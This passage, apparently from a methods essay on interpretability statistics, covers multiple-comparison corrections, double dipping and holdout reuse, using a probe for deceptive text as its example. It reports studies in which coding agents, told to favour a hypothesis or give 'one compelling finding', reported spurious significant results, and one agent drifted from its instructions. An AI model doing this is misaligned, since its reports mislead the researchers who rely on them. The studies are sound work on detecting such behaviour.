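In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) directly measured the effect of such choices in interpretability research. He studied circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a model's network that accounts for a behaviour, in GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven analytic choices, including the discovery method, the way of disabling components and the evaluation metric. He took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run.

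This produced 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on how many components. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers. A researcher who favoured either early or late layers could therefore have found many defensible analyses to support that view.

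The 73.2% overstates the disagreement about location, because much of it comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. At equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones, so they carried information. The study covers one task on one small, old model, and circuits differ from probes, so it gives no error rate for the attention head. But it does show that "every choice was defensible" is a weak defence. Fixing one choice in advance helped only a little. Standardising the evaluation metric, the choice that mattered most, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

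Coding agents now make such searches possible with little effort. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, a dataset that 73 human research teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times. Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. In another condition, the researchers told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

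Under this instruction, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates barely changed, with the share of significant results in the hypothesised direction rising from 18.7% to 26.0%, well within the uncertainty. Codex changed little, from 3 supportive verdicts to 5.

Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts without a stated rule for what would count as support. In half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt, it quoted a rule from the plan, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirming prompt, it did so in only 2 of 20. Twelve plans set no criterion, and at least 10 of those runs ended with a verdict of support. This evidence comes from one dataset and two agents, only one of which showed the effect clearly, but it illustrates why the declaration has to include a threshold for passing. Without one, a researcher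 can report every AUROC accurately and still decide afterwards that 0.61 is encouraging.

Reading the final report may not reveal the problem. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents personas with opposing beliefs, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports on methodological grounds, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. The persona effect may not hold for newer models, though. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

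The newer models resisted personas but still searched for significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna on 97 of 99 datasets. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

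### Correcting a search by replaying it

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can forget the data and start again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on getting a good result. They save the code and the p-value, u, of the analysis the agent reported, then draw many random subsamples of the original data. They run the code on each subsample to check whether the p-value is u or lower, meaning that the analysis looks at least as good there as it did originally. They then restart the agent on each subsample with the original prompt and record whether it chooses the same analysis.

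Let a₁ be the share of restarts that choose it on the favourable subsamples, and a₀ the share on the others. The corrected p-value is

p = u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable subsamples and on the others (a₁ = a₀), the p-value stays at u. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is favourable, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 restarts on favourable subsamples and in 32 of 500 on the others. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, which is weaker evidence but still significant at the 5% level.

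In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98.0% to 5.1%. On real datasets with fake treatments, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. But the corrected test missed many real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test specified in advance detected the effect 78.8% of the time, while the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time. When the effect was 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99.0% and 87.9%. Reaching the 5.1% rate required 640 restarts per analysis.

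The method works only under fairly strict conditions:

- The researcher must have written the prompt without regard to the data and left it alone afterwards.
- The reported analysis must have a p-value that would have been valid if someone had specified it in advance.
- The agent must describe its analysis truthfully and have a reasonable chance of choosing it again. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, no restart did.
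- The cases must be independent, or come in independent groups that the researcher keeps together.
- The agent's preference for favourable results must be similar on small subsamples and on the full data.

The rescue in the example fails the first condition because the researcher chose each variant after seeing the previous result, and Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly exclude such human revisions from their guarantee. Even if an agent had done the whole search from one fixed prompt, small subsamples would still be a problem. In most of the paper's simulations, each subsample contained a tenth of the data, which here would be about five deceptive and five honest texts. An AUROC from ten texts is too noisy to be a good guide to how the agent would behave with 100. For a small held-out set, collecting fresh cases is simpler and more reliable.

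### When post-hoc work is right

The failed cases are still worth examining, because they are the best source of ideas about what went wrong and the researcher already has them. Reading the misranked texts may reveal that the head responds to apologies, or that half the "honest" texts contain a false statement. Trying other layers and pooling rules can show which detector to test next. This exploration misleads only if the researcher presents what it finds as confirmed.

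A complete log makes exploration more useful. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) let a coding agent search for better ways to combine forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent could edit one script but not the program that scored it, and the log kept all 661 attempts from three separate searches. Shin added the holdout data only after the searches ended and scored each winning method on them once. During the search, the three winners had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than a simple average of the forecasts. On the holdout, the first two still beat the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third was 9% worse. With only 36 quarters in the holdout, none of these advantages was statistically significant. The log also showed that the agent drifted from its instructions not to combine the method with others. Shin notes that the procedure constrains the search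 but does not make the resulting p-values valid.

Reporting all the variants together is another legitimate use of the old cases. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs a set of defensible combinations and reports every result. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes this as a test of how robust an effect is. If the head scores between 0.55 and 0.62 under all 20 variants, readers learn that pooling was probably not the problem. If one variant reaches 0.71 and the other 19 stay near 0.55, they can see that 0.71 is exceptional. A researcher could also pick a favourable result from the set, and *Agentic Path Maps* warns that AI-made multiverses could make this easier. Reporting every variant, including those that did badly, protects against this.

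Fixing a bug can restore the declared test instead of replacing it, so bug fixes need to be treated separately from other post-hoc changes. Suppose the declaration specified an average over the answer's tokens, but the code run on the held-out data also included the prompt. Anyone can check this mismatch without knowing the AUROC. Calling ten cases ambiguous is different, because the declaration didn't define ambiguity and the researcher knew how each case affected the score. It helps to ask whether the researcher would have made the same change if it had lowered the score.

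Because the disappointing result prompted the search for bugs, the researcher should run the corrected code on every condition: the development data, both classes of held-out cases, and any baseline or rival detector that used the same code. If a fix raises the head from 0.58 to 0.66 but also raises a simple word-counting baseline from 0.55 to 0.65, the head's lead over the baseline has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01. The researcher should report the corrected result beside the original, explain the bug, and say when they found it. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues ask anyone who drops cases to also report the result with those cases included. In the example, that means reporting 0.58 next to 0.69.

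In Mahale's study, one of seven discovery methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library. He reported the failure and left the method out instead of repairing it, because the library itself was under test. He also recorded every departure from the plan in a dated, append-only file, noting whether he had decided on each one before or after seeing the affected result. One of his registered predictions passed its threshold on the pooled data but failed at 6 of 10 circuit sizes when he compared circuits of equal size. He published the registered result alongside the later breakdown because the pooled figure alone would have misled readers.

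## Searching many model components for a signal

The researcher has saved the activations of all 1,024 heads, though only one was declared, and can score them all on the same 100 held-out cases in minutes. Suppose a head in another layer reaches an AUROC of 0.70, the threshold the declared head missed. To judge this result, the researcher has to know how high the best of 1,024 heads would score if none of them carried any information about deception.

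### The best of 1,024 useless heads

A useless head has an average AUROC of 0.5. From one sample of cases to another, its score varies with a standard deviation of

SD = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of deceptive and honest cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the same value when W is 0.5. With 50 cases of each kind, the standard deviation is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058.

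A score of 0.70 is 3.45 standard deviations above 0.5, and only about 0.00028 of a normal distribution lies above that point, so a single useless head almost never reaches 0.70. With 1,024 useless heads, the chance that at least one reaches this pass bar is 1 − (1 − 0.00028)¹⁰²⁴, or about 25%. If the researcher may also flip a head's sign, the chance rises to 44%. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless head should score about 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.058, or 0.69, which is close to the researcher's 0.70.

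Many researchers search far more than 1,024 components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Among 16,000 useless features, the best should score about 0.73, and at least one will reach 0.70 about 99% of the time. Testing on more texts reduces the problem considerably. With 500 deceptive and 500 honest texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.018, and the best of 1,024 useless heads averages only 0.56.

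These figures assume that AUROCs follow a normal distribution and that the heads are independent. Extreme AUROCs are slightly rarer than the normal distribution implies, but correcting for this only lowers the 25% to about 22%. The independence assumption matters more, because heads in the same layer receive the same input and later layers receive the output of earlier ones. A sample of texts that raises one head's AUROC by chance will therefore often raise others. If the scores of every pair of useless heads had a correlation of 0.5, the best AUROC would average about 0.63, and the chance that any reached 0.70 would be about 6%.

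The same calculation applies to the score of 0.85 that led the researcher to choose the declared head. If the development data had 50 cases of each kind, the chance that any of 1,024 useless heads would reach 0.85 is less than one in a million, so the head must have detected a real pattern in those data, possibly a shortcut. With only 15 cases of each kind, the best useless head would average about 0.84, and luck alone could explain the score.

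### The dead salmon

Brain researchers faced this problem before AI researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and researchers often run a separate statistical test on each. Even at a threshold of p < 0.001, 130,000 tests with no real effect produce about 130 false positives.

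In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated the danger of searching many voxels for a signal by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal in each voxel during the photographs with the signal during rest. At p < 0.001, with a minimum of three neighbouring voxels, they found a cluster of active voxels in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column.

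Bennett and colleagues repeated the comparison with two standard corrections. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. No voxel remained active under either correction, even when they relaxed the permitted rate from 5% to 25%.

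All the major fMRI analysis packages included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues checked five journals for 2008 and found that 60–75% of the relevant studies corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers did. Others relied instead on a stricter fixed threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues reject this as unprincipled, because researchers applied the same cutoffs to 15,000 voxels as to 45,000. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections in fMRI.

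Searches for important features in machine-learning models have the same problem. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) calculate in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that testing 50 unimportant features at the 5% level gives a 92.3% chance of at least one false positive. As far as they know, researchers often ignore this in practice.

### Correcting for the search

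Suppose the researcher scores all 1,024 heads on 50 deceptive and 50 honest cases, and the six best heads score 0.77, 0.74, 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68. To pass a correction, a head's one-sided p-value must not exceed the limit that correction sets. The table gives the p-values and limits in units of 0.00001.

| AUROC | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
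| 0.77 | 0.16 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.9 |
| 0.74 | 1.8 | 4.88 | 4.89 | 9.8 |
| 0.72 | 7.5 | 4.88 | 4.89 | 14.6 |
| 0.71 | 14.8 | 4.88 | 4.90 | 19.5 |
| 0.70 | 28 | 4.88 | 4.90 | 24.4 |
| 0.68 | 96 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 29.3 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/1,024, or about 0.0000488, which corresponds to an AUROC threshold of about 0.726. Only the heads at 0.77 and 0.74 pass. If the researcher may flip signs, there are 2,048 tests and the threshold rises to about 0.736.

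Bonferroni keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one useless head passes can't exceed the sum of the heads' separate chances, which is at most 1,024 × 0.05/1,024. This holds whether or not the heads are correlated. But the strict threshold also excludes many heads with real signal. With 50 cases per class, a head with a true AUROC of 0.70 clears the 0.726 threshold only about 31% of the time, and one with a true AUROC of 0.65 about 8% of the time.

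Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never selects fewer heads. The researcher ranks the heads from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/1,024. If it passes, the researcher compares the next with 0.05/1,023, then 0.05/1,022, and so on until one fails. That head and all those after it in the ranking count as failures. In the example, the head at 0.72 has a p-value of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, above its limit of 4.89 × 10⁻⁵, so Holm's method selects the same two heads as Bonferroni. The method helps more in small sets. If four of five tests have passed, the fifth is compared with the full 0.05.

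The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. The limit for the head at rank k is k × 0.05/1,024. The researcher finds the head furthest down the list whose p-value is within its limit, and declares that head and all those above it. The head at 0.70 fails because its p-value of 0.00028 exceeds its limit of 0.000244, and none of the heads below it pass. The head at 0.71 passes, with a p-value of 0.000148 against a limit of 0.000195, so the method declares four heads.

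The two additional heads come with a weaker guarantee. Over many such searches, false positives will make up at most 5% of the declared heads on average, provided the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. In any one search the share may be higher, since a single false positive among four declared heads is 25%. If no head carries a signal, every declared head is a false positive, so the method also has at most a 5% chance of declaring any. If some heads do carry a signal, the chance of at least one false positive can be higher. The method is therefore suitable for drawing up a shortlist, but it doesn't justify picking the head at 0.71 from the list and presenting it alone as established.

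None of these three methods makes use of how strongly the heads are correlated. Bennett and colleagues point out that this makes Bonferroni too strict for brain scans, where neighbouring voxels have similar values. A permutation test solves the problem by repeating the whole search on data with no real signal:

1. Keep every head's score on each of the 100 texts unchanged.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that a random 50 texts count as deceptive.
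3. Calculate all 1,024 AUROCs with the shuffled labels, and record only the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
5. Count how many of the 999 recorded maxima are at least as high as the best real AUROC, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value for the best head.

Shuffling the labels breaks any connection between the scores and deception but preserves the correlations between heads. The new threshold is the AUROC that only 5% of the highest AUROCs from the shuffles exceed. If the heads were independent, it would be about 0.726, as with Bonferroni. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be about 0.705, and a head with a true AUROC of 0.70 would pass about 46% of the time, compared with 31% at the 0.726 threshold. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold would fall to about 0.65. If no head carries any information, the chance that at least one passes is still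 5%.

This guarantee holds only if each shuffle repeats everything the researcher did with the labels. If the search covered four pooling rules and both signs, the maximum has to cover them too. If the researcher fitted each head's direction on these 100 texts, the program must refit all 1,024 directions after every shuffle, which can take a lot of computing. If the texts come in pairs, with an honest and a deceptive answer to each question, the program should swap labels only within pairs. A person's decisions while looking at the results are harder to repeat, so the test doesn't correct for a rescue like the one in the previous section.

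### Testing one head alone

The researcher can avoid correcting for 1,024 tests by choosing one head on the development data, by any method, and testing only that head on fresh cases. The number of heads searched doesn't matter, because the fresh cases didn't influence the choice. With 50 cases per class, the 5% bar is again about 0.595. A head with a true AUROC of 0.70 clears it about 98% of the time, compared with 31% under Bonferroni, and a head with a true AUROC of 0.65 clears it about 84% of the time, compared with 8%.

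This comparison makes the single test look better than it is, because it assumes that the researcher has already picked the right head and doesn't count the cases used to pick it. Suppose there are 200 cases, half of them deceptive, and that one head has a true AUROC of 0.70 while the other 1,023 are useless and independent. If the researcher tests every head on all 200 cases, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.66, and the real head exceeds it about 86% of the time. If the researcher instead chooses the best head on half the cases and tests it on the other half, the real head ranks first in the first half only about 58% of the time, and the chance that it ranks first and then passes the test is about 57%.

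A compromise is to select the ten best heads in the first half and test only those ten in the second half with a Bonferroni correction, which sets a threshold of about 0.65. This finds the real head about 74% of the time. Bennett and colleagues allow the same approach in brain imaging, where a researcher may use a lenient threshold to choose a region and then test that region on independent data.

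Splitting the data is therefore not the most sensitive way to find a signal, but it lets the researcher search freely without counting every pooling rule, subgroup and abandoned idea. A corrected search is valid only if the correction covers all of them. The fresh cases also give an unbiased estimate of how well the head works, and they can come from a different source.

### The winner's curse

A correction for multiple tests can show that a head's result is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't correct the score. As in the earlier comparison of twenty detectors, the highest score overstates true performance on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If all 1,024 heads had a true AUROC of 0.60, the best would score about 0.78 on 100 cases but would average 0.60 on new ones.

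A strict threshold makes the exaggeration worse. A head with a true AUROC of 0.70 passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.726 only when chance raises its measured score, and in the searches where it passes, that score averages about 0.76. A researcher who reports such a score has found a real signal but overstated its strength. Correcting this requires estimating the AUROC again on cases that weren't used to select the head.

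Brain researchers argued about this problem in 2009. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted correlations as high as 0.96 between brain activity and personality measures. Neither quantity can be measured precisely enough to expect a correlation that high. When a person's score varies from one test to the next, it correlates more weakly with anything else. With a reliability of about 0.8 for the personality scales and 0.7 for the scans, even a perfect underlying relationship should give an observed correlation of only about 0.75 (√(0.8 × 0.7)).

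Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had calculated a correlation for each voxel, selected voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to reach p < 0.01, so the selected voxels were bound to show a strong correlation. They also searched price changes over 10 trading days for 3,315 securities traded in New York, and found a group whose changes had a correlation of −0.87 with temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska.

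*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for selecting something and then analysing it with the same data. According to Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they examined a year of fMRI papers from five leading journals and found double dipping in 57 of 134. Double dipping can produce a false effect even when the selection and the final test use different comparisons. In a simulation described by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the researchers chose a region because it responded more to condition A than to condition D. The region then seemed to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01), although the simulated difference was zero. Choosing voxels with a high response to A had favoured those where noise happened to raise that response. The false effect disappeared when the researchers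 used independent data to choose the region.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the criticism overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on valid methods for testing whether an effect exists. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) describes the inflation as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor limited to fMRI. Neither objection shows that the reported correlations are the right size. Vul and colleagues accept that a properly corrected test can establish that some correlation exists, although they doubt that all the studies corrected properly. Even with a proper correction, the true correlation can be much weaker than the published figure.

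A researcher with no fresh cases can at least report all the results instead of only the best one. In a passage quoted by Discover, Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that researchers can report every location in the brain equally, with a correction for the number of tests. For the model, this would mean publishing all 1,024 AUROCs, so that readers can see whether the best head scores well above the rest.

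### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Sparse-autoencoder features are often correlated, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. If two features respond to almost the same texts and one has a high AUROC, the other will too, even if it adds no information beyond the first. Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method from 2018, test whether each feature adds information beyond the others while controlling the false discovery rate.

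Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The task was to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and recorded their values on 4,096 sentences.

For each feature, a program generates an artificial companion, the knockoff, without using the sentiment labels. The knockoffs should be so similar to the originals statistically that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. A logistic regression then predicts sentiment from the 512 features and 512 knockoffs together. It gives each feature a weight β and its knockoff a weight β̃, and the feature's result is

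W = |β| − |β̃|

If a feature adds nothing, its knockoff is equally likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The 0.1 is the target false discovery rate. If 20 features beat their knockoffs by at least t and one loses by at least t, the ratio is 2/20, which just meets the target. In Enkhbayar's data, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features reached it, so by the formula, at most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by that much. Useless features would be very unlikely to produce a split of 129 to 11, so many of the 129 probably carry information about sentiment.

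Enkhbayar goes further, calling the features "genuine" and stating that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The 10% is an average over repeated runs, so this set may contain a higher share of false features. Enkhbayar used one random seed, and another set of knockoffs might well have selected a somewhat different group of features.

The guarantee also requires knockoffs that accurately imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with a similar pattern of correlations, but autoencoder features are distributed very differently. Most are zero much of the time, and one of the ten best was active on only 5.2% of inputs, whereas a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping a feature with its knockoff therefore changes the joint distribution, so the true false discovery rate is unknown.

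The study found no evidence that the other 383 features add information, which is a weaker result than the paper's claim that they are noise. A feature can carry plenty of information about sentiment and still fail because another feature carries the same information, or because its effect is too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences.

As evidence of a clear separation, Enkhbayar reports that the selected features had an average W 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones. The standardised difference between the groups, Cohen's d, was 1.79. But the features were selected by their W, so a gap was guaranteed, which is another case of double dipping. Comparing the top quarter of normally distributed noise with the rest gives a ratio of about 2 and, calculated in the same way, a Cohen's d of about 2.7. The only accuracy reported, 77.4%, is for sentences used to fit the classifier,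 so it isn't an independent check either.

In this form, the method also needs more texts than attention heads to estimate the correlations reliably, and the researcher has only 100 texts for 1,024 heads.

### Comparing with random networks

All the corrections so far compare a result with chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that for neural networks this test is often too easy to pass. It begins with an equivalent of the salmon, a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over tokens. At each layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

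The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. They call this the easy case because they expect the correlations to disappear under a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the harder cases, a probe does far better than chance but no better than a probe on a random network.

To detect these cases, the researchers compared the trained model with 100 copies whose weights they had randomised. They trained the same kind of probe on each copy and calculated

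p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (100 + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. In a test on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. Probes trained to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

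Random networks do this well because their activations still depend on the words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different vectors, and random layers don't erase the difference. A probe can therefore learn which words are common in positive reviews. Its success shows that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, but gives no evidence that the network has computed anything about sentiment.

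A third experiment separated the information already in the word vectors from what the later layers added. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160m, a slightly larger relative of the model in the knockoff study, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer. The trained model had added some spatial information, but comparing it with guessing would have made that contribution look much larger.

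For the attention heads, the researcher could randomise the model 100 times, repeat the whole search in each copy, and record the best AUROC from each. The implications of random copies scoring as well as the original model depend on the claim. If the claim is that the head can help flag deceptive text, this result suggests that the deception is detectable from the wording, and a simple text classifier might work just as well. If the claim is that the model represents its own deception in this head, the AUROC no longer supports it.

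Failing this test doesn't prove the information is absent. In the sentiment experiment, the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though it never became significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns against concluding that the layers that failed the parts-of-speech test lack grammatical information, since much of it was already in the word vectors.

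The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several explanations may fit a network equally well, which no correction for chance can fix. In its simplest example, two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. Either component alone is enough to explain the output, so the data can't single one out.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in real language models. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some searches and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but did the same job. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency produced different circuits. The study doesn't cover deception, but it is a reason not to call the top-ranked head in a search "the deception head", because another head might do the same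 job and might have ranked first with a slightly different sample.

### Real correlations and shortcuts

A head can pass every correction for multiple tests and still not detect deception. One example is the head described earlier that responds only to finance. Suppose 70% of the deceptive texts and 30% of the honest ones are about finance. If we pair each deceptive text with each honest one, only the deceptive text is about finance in 49% of pairs, and the head ranks these correctly. In another 42%, both texts are about finance or neither is, and these ties count half. The AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

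This correlation is real, so more data will only make it more significant. With 500 cases per class, 0.70 is about 11 standard deviations above chance, far beyond any Bonferroni threshold. The permutation test doesn't help, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with finance as well as with deception. The head will also pass a test on new cases from the same source. A comparison with random networks may reveal the problem, since a random network can also pick up words about money.

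Molnar and colleagues similarly warn that a machine-learning model can use anything associated with the outcome, so finding that a feature helps prediction doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome or results from it. Statistical corrections can establish that the head's scores are related to the labels, but we need the topic-swapped texts described earlier to test whether deception explains the relationship.

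## Reusing the same evaluation cases

The researcher's 100 held-out cases gave a fair test of the declared head because they hadn't influenced the choice of that head. They can't do the same for the next detector, because the researcher now knows that the first one scored an AUROC of 0.58 and has read the texts it ranked badly. Adaptive reuse means testing new hypotheses on cases whose earlier results helped shape them. It can produce false successes even if the researcher tests only one new detector in each round and reports them all. Some methods make limited reuse safe by restricting what the researcher learns from each test.

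### What a test reveals about its cases

Bits are one way to measure a leak. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ possibilities. The table shows how much a researcher could learn from one test on 50 deceptive and 50 honest cases.

| What the researcher sees | Possible results | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| The exact AUROC, without ties | 2,501 | 11.3 |
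| Which cases the detector got wrong | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |
| The texts and their labels | Practically unlimited | No useful limit |

Giving a researcher the list of a detector's errors is enough to make the test set useless, because the list can reveal every label. If the researcher submits a detector that calls all 100 texts honest, its errors are exactly the 50 deceptive texts. A second detector can then score perfectly by looking up the answers, without any ability to detect deception.

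An honest researcher wouldn't do this deliberately, but might do a milder version by accident. Suppose several of the misranked honest texts contain apologies, so the researcher adjusts the detector to ignore apologies, and the AUROC rises. It would rise on these 100 cases whether apologies confuse the head in general or just happen to be common among these few texts.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

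A researcher can badly overfit the held-out cases even if each test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose they score 100 useless heads on these cases and record only whether each head's AUROC is above or below 0.5. They then flip the sign of every head below 0.5 and average all 100 into a new detector. On new cases, this detector has an AUROC of 0.5. But on the held-out cases, its AUROC will average about 0.87 if the heads are independent and their scores are normally distributed. The best single head, with either sign, would reach only about 0.66.

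After the flips, every head has a small lucky advantage on these particular cases. Averaging adds up these advantages, while the rest of the noise partly cancels out.

A Bonferroni correction doesn't help. The researcher ran 101 tests, so the corrected significance threshold is 0.05/101, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, and 0.87 passes easily. But the correction assumes that the last detector would have been the same whatever the earlier results. Each of the 100 answers could have gone either way, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible final detectors. Even a perfect ranking of the 100 cases couldn't meet a threshold of 0.05 divided by that number.

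Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A correction for multiple tests works if the full set of hypotheses is known and independent of the held-out data, but not if the choice of hypotheses depends on earlier analyses of those data. They illustrate the danger with a synthetic experiment inspired by the statistician David Freedman. In 1983, Freedman simulated variables that had no relationship with the outcome and selected the ones that looked significant. When he ran a regression with only those variables on the same data, he found significant relationships that didn't exist.

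### How many cases adaptive testing needs

If the researcher fixes k hypotheses before seeing the test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of cases:

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

The score must be an average over cases, such as accuracy. ε is the largest error the researcher will accept, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε. With both set to 0.05, testing one hypothesis requires 738 cases, testing a thousand requires 2,120, and testing a million requires 3,501. The sample size grows logarithmically with k, so each thousandfold increase in hypotheses adds about 1,380 cases.

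Adaptive questions, which can depend on earlier answers, require many more evaluation cases than questions fixed in advance. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) give the worst-case number of cases needed to answer k adaptive questions accurately as proportional to √k, so asking 1,000 times as many questions requires about 32 times as many cases.

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) express the same relationship as the number of questions that n cases can support. This number grows exponentially with n when the hypotheses are fixed in advance. When the hypotheses are adaptive, testing each one on a fresh part of the data supports a number of questions only proportional to n, and more sophisticated methods raise this to about n². These growth rates leave out constants, so 100 cases can't necessarily answer 10,000 adaptive questions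 safely.

Dwork and colleagues explain adaptive error by counting bits. If everything the researcher has learned from the test cases fits into b bits, at most 2ᵇ different next tests could follow. If each of these tests has a false-positive probability of β, the probability that the chosen test gives a false positive is at most 2ᵇ × β. Ten unrestricted yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 possible next tests. To keep the error at 5%, the researcher would have to use a significance threshold of 0.05/1,024. This is the same threshold as for a search through all 1,024 heads, and it requires an AUROC of about 0.726.

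This reasoning gives an upper limit on the damage from the first failed test only if the researcher has seen nothing about the cases except the AUROC of 0.58. There would then be 2,501 possible next tests, one for each possible AUROC, and a second detector would need an AUROC of about 0.74 to show that it beats chance. But the researcher has also read the texts, so no such calculation applies.

### Thresholdout: hiding the result unless it disagrees

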